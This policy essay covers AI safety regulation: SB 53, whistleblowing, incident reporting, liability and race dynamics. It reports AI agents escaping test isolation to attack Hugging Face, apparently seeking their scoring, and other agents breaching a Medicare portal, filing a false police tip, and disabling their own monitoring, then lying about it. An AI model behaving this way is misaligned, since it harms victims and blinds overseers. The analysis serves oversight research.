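*Trust but Verify* supports this approach as a first step but treats verification as unfinished. The law produces evidence about fast-changing risks without fixing the precautions in advance. California still has to make important choices, such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. Singer's team wants the state to strengthen the organisations that can evaluate models and assess companies, make sure the government gets enough information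 about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

Americans for Responsible Innovation was harsher in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objecting that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The two assessments are compatible, because California can punish a developer for breaking its framework but has no routine way to find out when one has. The state can't easily fix this through regulation either. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general make rules, but the final version has the Department of Technology send recommendations to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*.

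The required level of detail matters because a developer can write one document for the public and another for the law. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for being the first to do this. Alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company has a "frontier compliance framework". Calvin considers this framework weaker and says it has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If only the compliance document counts as the framework under SB 53, Anthropic could depart from its Responsible Scaling Policy without breaching the duty to follow its framework.

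To close this gap, California would do better to require the binding framework to cover certain subjects, including internal deployment, and leave companies free to promise more elsewhere. It could instead treat every public safety promise as part of the framework, but companies would then have a reason to promise less.

### Protecting whistleblowers

Auditors can miss problems they don't know to look for, and employees can point them to those problems. This is one reason the working group behind California's approach stressed whistleblower protection. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

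Late amendments to California's AI law narrowed its whistleblower protections, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final text gives special protection only to employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learns that a customer has got around a safeguard doesn't qualify, nor does a contractor who labels data. California's general employment law protects many workers who report illegal conduct, but a worrying decision by a developer may be legal, so a worker who reports it may not be protected.

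The law covers safety staff, who are often the people most likely to see a suppressed test result, so calling its protection an "illusion" is a little strong. But a company could reduce the number of protected people by giving sensitive work to contractors. Evaluators who work inside a developer but aren't its employees would also need protection. The simplest remedy is to protect everyone who works on a company's systems, whoever employs them.

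An anonymous internal channel helps only if someone above the executives responds. The public learned about the warnings at OpenAI from a newspaper, which is a poor channel for information that might include trade secrets or instructions useful to attackers. A public body with cleared technical staff could receive such reports confidentially and ask an auditor to investigate those that seem credible. Some reports would be mistaken, so the body would have to hear the company's side before it acted.

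### What the scorecards measure

Outsiders without access to the companies can still compare the companies' promises with public documents. The main study of this kind examines commitments that are no longer current. In 2023, 15 companies made voluntary promises to the Biden White House on matters such as testing and security, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights against theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

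The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives companies letter grades for their overall safety practices. Independent experts assign the grades using public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, which included Meta and xAI, got a D or lower. The grades predate the break-ins of 2026 and the White House accord, so they are a poor guide to how the companies behave now.

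Both methods reward disclosure, which isn't the same as good conduct. A company may guard its weights well but say little about how, since the details would help thieves, and so score zero like a company that does nothing. The more dangerous error is to give a developer points for publishing a description of its monitoring when the monitoring works badly. METR's October review suggests that readers of Anthropic's public report would have made roughly this mistake.

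The result also depends on which promises the scorers count. When Calvin listed nine things that he thought contradicted Anthropic's talk of caution, Amodei replied that several were ordinary business and that the company "could have handled" others better. As evidence of caution, he listed costly decisions such as strict biological safeguards and refusing to sell to companies based in China. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei was also defending the changes to Anthropic's scaling policy, which withdrew its promise to pause. A scorer who checks only the current policy would find no broken promise, because the company withdrew the promise before having to act on it. Scorecards should therefore keep old versions of policies and record withdrawn promises separately. They would also be more reliable if an auditor with inside access checked a random sample of the entries.

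## Reporting incidents, responding and assigning liability

Tests and audits will miss some failures, and someone has to respond to them. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or gained unauthorised access, and a near miss is one in which it nearly did. The natural order is to detect the problem, contain it, tell the people affected, tell the authorities, warn other developers and countries, investigate, correct the cause, and settle who pays.

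### Who does what

Developers have the best chance of detecting an incident because they hold the records of what their agents did, but they can still miss it. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General filed against OpenAI, the company says it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it days later. Under the safety chapter of the EU's code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers that sign should also check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and give customers and other outsiders a way to report problems.

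The developer also has to stop the agents, cancel any passwords or keys they hold and preserve the records for investigators. The victim has to secure its own systems, so the developer should tell it about the break-in at once, even before understanding the cause.

The developer then tells the authority, so there must be a government office to receive such reports. Qiao and colleagues found stable arrangements for this in only about a quarter of the 24 countries they examined. The developer should warn other developers directly if their models might fail in the same way. Its government is better placed to warn other governments, but if one of them is the victim, the developer should warn it without waiting for its own government to do so.

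The developer usually investigates first and corrects the fault, but it has a reason to prefer explanations that blame bad luck. An independent evaluator should check both the findings and the repair. For the most serious cases, a public body with the power to demand records should lead the investigation, as air accident investigators do. The United States has no such body for AI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has had to use subpoenas, and he complains that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Finally, the parties, their insurers or a court decide who pays.

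### What developers must report

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone dies or suffers injury because of unauthorised access to a model's weights.
- Someone dies or suffers injury because the developer loses control of a model.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The bar is the same as in the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.
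- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

New York uses almost the same words in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), but sets a shorter deadline in the Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's framework, which is a standard form for reports. The OECD lists it as non-binding in *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*.

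| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | The four kinds above | The same four kinds | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious cybersecurity breach | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of rights |
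| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms, after learning of the model's involvement | None |
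| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | None fixed; the OECD plans to take reports through its AI Incidents Monitor |
| Near misses | Only the deception category | Only the deception category | Only as supporting data in a report on a serious incident | Yes, as "hazards" |
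| Internal deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes, over the model's whole lifecycle | Not named, but the definition includes development |
| Status | In force | Applies from 1 January 2027 | In force for signatories | Voluntary |

If a developer learned on 1 March 2027 that thieves had copied a frontier model's weights and used them to injure someone, it would have to report to New York by 4 March, to the EU by 6 March and to California by 16 March. A short deadline gives the authority time to act, but the first report will contain guesses. The EU sensibly asks for the basic facts first, followed by updates at least every four weeks and a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal, explains that developers have to report what they know and record what is missing.

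Only seven of the 29 items on the OECD form are compulsory. The date, the country, and the names of the AI system and its developer are all optional. This makes it easier for a member of the public to file a report, but an analyst couldn't use a report without dates to measure how long a developer took to disclose the incident.

None of the four sets of rules requires the developer to tell the victim. California's law lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities", which is broader. Requiring developers to notify victims, for example within 72 hours, would be an easy improvement.

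Near misses are the other large gap. They happen more often than disasters and can reveal the same faults without the harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries. Its framework includes how close an event came to causing harm, whether reporters stay anonymous, whether anyone enforces the duty to report, and what happens after a report. In US aviation, NASA, which cannot punish anyone, receives confidential reports of near misses, and pilots who report promptly get some protection from penalties. AI developers could have a similar voluntary channel alongside the compulsory one, though a company should not be able to escape a penalty for serious harm by calling it a near miss.

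### Three incidents in 2026

In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, while Hugging Face thought they were looking for the answers. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face also found that the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets.

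Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced it publicly on 21 July, which was less than three weeks after the attack began. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped from the test environment. OpenAI may therefore have had the relevant evidence well before it understood what was happening.

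*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state's law didn't apply to the Hugging Face attack, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls the gap a mistake. The EU's reporting duty is wider. The EU AI Act's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act binds companies that put models on the EU market, but the agents in a test may run on a model that nobody ever sells. In July the AI Office still had no power to fine anyone for failing to report.

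In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Data-breach laws wouldn't have helped much, because they usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, and that organisation can't report one it doesn't know about.

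Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that, also in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably misled nobody, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A more convincing tip could have drawn detectives towards an innocent person, which would make this a hazard in the OECD's sense. The false tip wouldn't count as an incident under California's law, which might not even cover a small model like Haiku.

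The table below compares the three delays with the deadlines that would be most relevant to a break-in. For the second and third cases, the count starts at the event itself.

| Case | Delay | Against New York's 72 hours | Against the EU's 5 days | Against California's 15 days | Did a duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Less than three weeks from the start of the attack to the public announcement | Met if OpenAI learned on or after 18 July | Met if it learned on or after 16 July | Met if it learned on or after 6 July | Arguably in the EU; not in California or New York |
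| Medicare portal | 63 to 121 days | At least 21 times as long | At least 12 times as long | At least 4 times as long | None clearly; in the EU only if the breach was "serious" |
| Philadelphia police | About 60 days | About 20 times as long | About 12 times as long | About 4 times as long | None |

The first comparison favors OpenAI, because a public announcement isn't a report to an authority. The other two may be unfair to it, because every legal deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident or learns that its model was involved. If OpenAI found out about the Medicare breach in September and told Australia the next day, it would have met even New York's deadline.

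That is a serious weakness in the laws, since a developer that monitors its agents badly gets more time to report. New York's wording is slightly better because the reporting period can start once the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief, even if it hasn't reached a conclusion. Lawmakers could go further and start the period when a competent developer should have noticed the incident.

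### What developers chose to disclose

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. A month later, 27 cases were public. But Xinhua reports that OpenAI had acknowledged to California's investigators that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. The public therefore knew about roughly a third of the cases at most. Many of the others may have been trivial, but nobody outside the company can confirm this without the details, which Bonta alleges OpenAI refused to provide.

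Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models between 30 July and 9 September. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

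Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the four developers, because a company that searches more of its records will find more incidents, and each company decides for itself what to count.

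One of OpenAI's disclosures may fit California's deception category. In October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as Boone notes. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This was not a test designed to provoke deception, so the main question would be whether the incident showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. The public can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts such reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries every year from 1 January 2027.

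OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Its June proposal for a federal law had limited incident reporting to "deployed models". The change is welcome, though a company that has already had to publish its worst incidents also has an interest in making its rivals do the same.

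### Warning other developers

Developers have a private channel for warning each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Since March 2025, the members have had a voluntary agreement to tell each other about flaws in their models, people trying to attack them, and worrying new abilities. This is useful because an attack that works on one company's model often works on another's. A company may also be willing to tell a few rivals, under an agreement, about a flaw it considers too risky to publish.

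The Forum can't replace a public reporting system. A member that keeps quiet faces no legal penalty, and a regulator can't see which warnings a member received and ignored. The agreement also doesn't cover Chinese developers or the many businesses that run open-weight models. Rivals who share information must also be careful not to break competition law, which is a reason to keep the exchange narrow.

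The events of 2026 suggest that public warnings matter as well. Anthropic disclosed its first break-ins nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and Meta and Google followed in August and September. The announcement may have prompted the others to search their records, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Most of OpenAI's published cases dated from May or June, so a quick warning might have prompted those searches before the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI may not have recognised the cases in time to give one.

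A government office that received incident reports could send a short warning to all developers, including those outside the Forum, and to other governments, without naming the company or the victim. Someone would first have to remove details that would help attackers, and a specialist agency would probably do this better than an emergency office with many other duties.

### Negligence and reasonable care

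In most countries, someone who suffers harm can sue for negligence even without a law specific to AI. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. In an American case from 1947, Judge Learned Hand gave a test of reasonable care. A defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The developer in the earlier example, which skipped $50 million of testing that would have prevented $400 million of expected harm, would be negligent under this test.

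Courts rarely have such clear figures, so they also look at what other companies do. A claimant could therefore use voluntary standards, such as safety frameworks, the Seoul commitments and the White House accord, as evidence of what a careful developer does, even though they are not law. A developer that ignored its own published rules would find it particularly hard to argue that those rules were unreasonable.

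Following industry practice doesn't fully protect a developer either. In 1932, Hand's court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug companies supplied them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could likewise hold a developer responsible for harm caused by a poorly isolated test environment, even if every other frontier developer isolated theirs just as badly.

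Like SB 53, this use of voluntary standards gives companies a reason to promise less. Courts could weaken that incentive by treating a promise that goes well beyond common practice as evidence of what the company knew, but not as the legal minimum.

Claimants face other obstacles. It may be impossible to establish which training decision led a model to behave as it did, and the developer has the records. American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. Many victims lose too little to justify a lawsuit, and a victim who never learns of a break-in can't sue, which is another reason to require notification.

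### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He based the case on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law rather than SB 53's definition of an incident, so he doesn't need to find a victim with large losses. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares.

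The main factual dispute is likely to be whether OpenAI should have expected the attack. Bonta argues that it was "entirely foreseeable", because the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without enough supervision. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. On this view, the agents' independence does not excuse OpenAI, because people decided where to run the agents and how closely to watch them.

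OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to its technical reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general. Other developers did have similar incidents, which may help OpenAI argue that it was no less careful than its rivals, but the tugboat case shows why a common failing is not always a defence.

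Bonta wants a court order requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. He also asks for the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalties depend almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, the two defendants together would owe $400,000. If it counted a violation for each of a million people who read a misleading safety claim, they would owe $5 billion. California courts have sometimes counted by the number of people misled.

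The order could matter more than the money, because it could force OpenAI to change how it isolates and monitors its agents. Public nuisance claims have led to large settlements before, such as the $305 million that three companies agreed to pay in 2019 to end a long-running case brought by California cities and counties over lead paint. OpenAI may argue that there is no continuing nuisance because it has already improved its safeguards. Bonta's case is only weeks old, and his allegations are unproven.

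A judge who orders changes will have to decide technical details that a legislature or regulator would normally settle, and the order would bind only OpenAI. Still, the suit has already been useful because the public learned from it that there were more than 80 incidents.

### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

Liability works best for harms a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause harm H, a court would then hold the company liable with probability q, and the company could pay at most W. The company's expected cost is p × q × the smaller of H and W. In the earlier invented example, H was $10 trillion and W was $100 billion, so even a company certain to lose in court would bear only 1% of the harm. With an even chance of winning, it would bear 0.5% on average.

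A company also has no further financial reason to limit the damage once it exceeds the value of everything the company owns. Its shareholders can usually lose only what they invested.

Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, because an insurer that had to pay for accidents would inspect the developer's safeguards and charge careless companies more. But insurers can cover only limited losses, and they have little experience in estimating the chance of an AI disaster. American nuclear law combines insurance with a shared pool, to which every reactor operator must contribute after a serious accident at any plant. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to monitor each other's safety, though it would also make careful companies pay for careless ones and would still run out in a large enough disaster.

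The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using lawsuits over smaller harms to make companies pay in advance for harms they could never cover afterwards. Suppose one kind of carelessness causes 1,000 minor break-ins for every $10 trillion disaster. The company could pay $100 billion of that, which leaves $9.9 trillion, or $9.9 billion for each minor break-in. If courts added that sum to the damages in each minor case, the company would face the full expected cost while still solvent.

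It is hard to estimate how many minor break-ins there are for every disaster. If there were a million, the extra charge should be only $9.9 million. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages will rarely be constitutional if they reach ten or more times the ordinary damages. A break-in that did $1 million of damage would therefore usually support less than $10 million in punitive damages, however dangerous the carelessness behind it.

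A legislature could instead set a fixed charge for each serious loss of control. The charge would be easier to predict, but a developer that had to pay whenever it reported an incident would have a strong reason not to look for incidents. The charge would need to be much lower for incidents that developers found and reported promptly than for those that a victim, an auditor or an employee revealed.

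## Keeping competition between developers from eroding safety

Penalties and damages change what a developer gains by skimping on safety, but that gain also depends on what its rivals do. A company that would spend two more months on testing if everyone else did may skip the tests if it expects a competitor to launch first. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, shows how this can happen even when every company would prefer to be careful.

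### A race between two developers

Suppose developers A and B each choose to be careful or to rush. The numbers below are invented and combine profit, reputation and each company's share of the danger. A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B is careful, developer A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had been careful. Promising to be careful doesn't change this by itself, because each would still gain by breaking the promise.

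Now suppose an inspector has probability q of catching a company that rushes and imposes a penalty F when it does. Against a careful rival, rushing is then worth 4 − qF on average and staying careful is worth 3, so care is stable when qF is at least 1. A penalty of 2 works only if the inspector catches at least half of the companies that rush, while a penalty of 10 works if the inspector catches one in ten. A penalty of 0.5 is too small even if the inspector catches them all.

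Real developers may face a milder game. If a company that rushed alone got a payoff of 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because its own careless model might ruin it, a careful company with a careful rival would have no reason to switch. Each would only need confidence that the other would be careful. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks companies can shift the payoffs in this direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but it is one competitor's account of its own good influence, and Amodei accepts that there is also a commercial race to the bottom.

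A company can also promise to slow down on condition that its rivals do the same. If B has made this promise, A gets 3 by joining and 2 by staying out, because B would then rush as well. If B has not made it, A's own promise still leaves it free to rush, so A loses nothing by making it. The arrangement is weaker the longer it takes to notice cheating. Suppose that in a 12-month race, a company gets 3 a month by keeping its promise, while a cheat gets 4 a month until its rival notices and 2 a month afterwards. The cheat then comes out ahead if it goes unnoticed for more than six months.

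Some existing promises are too vague to have this effect. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, so rivals could not rely on the promise when making plans. Anthropic's policy of delaying if its competitors can show that their models are safe has a similar problem, since Anthropic judges whether they have shown it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira, 2022) modelled companies that could choose whether to sign a safety pledge. In the model, pledges led to safer behaviour when signatories who broke them faced sanctions.

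### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

The two-developer game cannot show what happens when there are more companies, when they hate losing to each other, or when they know how far ahead their rivals are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model to answer these questions. It has four main quantities:

- n is the number of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.
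- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters a lot compared with risk-taking.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 to 1.
- e is enmity, also from 0 to 1. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In one model of an AI race, the team with the highest c − s wins, where c is a team's capability and s is its level of safety, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, so e measures how much a team loses when a rival wins safely instead.

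Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses the safety level s = μ/(ne), capped at 1. A small cut in safety, d, raises a team's chance of winning by d/μ. Winning is worth es more to the team than losing, so the cut raises its expected payoff by esd/μ. The cut also makes the wins it would have had anyway, 1/n of the total, more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by d/n. The two effects are equal when es/μ = 1/n, which gives the formula.

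If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e), again up to 1, so stronger teams are more cautious than weaker ones. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin over the second team, m, matters. The second team could overtake only by cutting its safety below s − m, and it would rather let the leader win if (1 − e)s is at least s − m. The leader can therefore raise s only to m/e without being overtaken, so a leader that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions.

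These formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is at its maximum (e = 1).

| Importance of skill (μ) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every column of the table, and the danger is far greater when risk-taking matters more than skill. Enmity between teams also matters. In the first row, halving it would cut the risk from 50% to zero if no team knew any team's capability, including its own.

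*Racing to the precipice* concludes in its abstract, surprisingly, that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other. Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row, but moving from private to public knowledge can lower the risk. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both, because a team with a clear lead has less reason to skimp on safety.

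The results depend on the strong assumptions that one team takes the whole prize, luck plays no part after the start, and every precaution slows a team down. The model also has no regulator and no second race in which to punish a cheat. Real developers share a market, lose customers after accidents, and compete again every few months. Some safety work also makes a product more useful. The percentages in the table are therefore not real-world estimates, although the direction of the effects of enmity and a narrow lead seems more robust.

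Later models relaxed some of these assumptions. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager let chance influence who wins, and found that knowing rivals' capabilities can then reduce the risk. An earlier model by Han and the same three colleagues (2020) treated the race as a series of rounds in which companies copy whoever is doing well. In that model, the case for regulation depended on how soon the race could be won and how likely skipping precautions was to cause a disaster. Under some conditions, rules held back innovation with little benefit to safety.

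### The employees' letter of July 2026

People inside the companies describe a situation much like the one in the models. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published an open letter on 28 July. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has since reached 1,171 signatories. They write that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

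The letter asks for mechanisms to slow or stop AI development, but does not call for using them yet. It doesn't specify what to measure or who would measure it. The letter matters because of who signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Each now knows that the others have publicly admitted the problem, which makes a conditional promise easier to propose. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing these mechanisms before the government gets involved.

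### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He wrote that researchers can learn this from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

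On 30 November, Dario Amodei outlined a law whose most novel part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, during which it may use the model for safety and security work.

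Suppose a developer produces such a model every 120 days and immediately puts each one to work on its successor. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to 210 days and cut the number of generations per year by 43%. A 60-day wait would cut it by a third, and Anthropic's 14 days by about a tenth. These are upper limits, because the older models would keep working during the wait. A developer could try to avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into several small ones, so the law should count the total improvement since the last wait.

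Amodei would have the government enforce the wait. Government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. In *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) notes that the government could block an internal training run as well as a release, and calls this close to "a license to train". Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research. He now prefers blocking models that cross capability thresholds without matching safeguards, because a company can then speed up by becoming safer.

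Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights and improve its alignment work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the delay is evidence against the simplest version of the race game, in which no company would slow down alone. But a company could present an ordinary delay as a sacrifice, and Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments. Evaluators inside the company could at least check how it used the time.

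### Limits measured by perplexity

Hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on AI capability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

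The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Perplexity is e raised to this number. If a model gives the two tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing evenly among four possibilities each time. A lower score is better. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so they also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss".

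In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published eight days before Altman and Brockman's proposal, Pachocki (2026) reported OpenAI's scores for 13 models on predicting the same set of the company's own code, which was not in their training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the score fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate but only five to six months at the new one, so companies would have little time to negotiate a limit before reaching it.

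Perplexity has two advantages over older measures. It remains informative even after models can solve every problem on a fixed benchmark, and it reflects better training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. Altman wants to discuss perplexity under the White House accord, whose signatories agreed to work out common standards.

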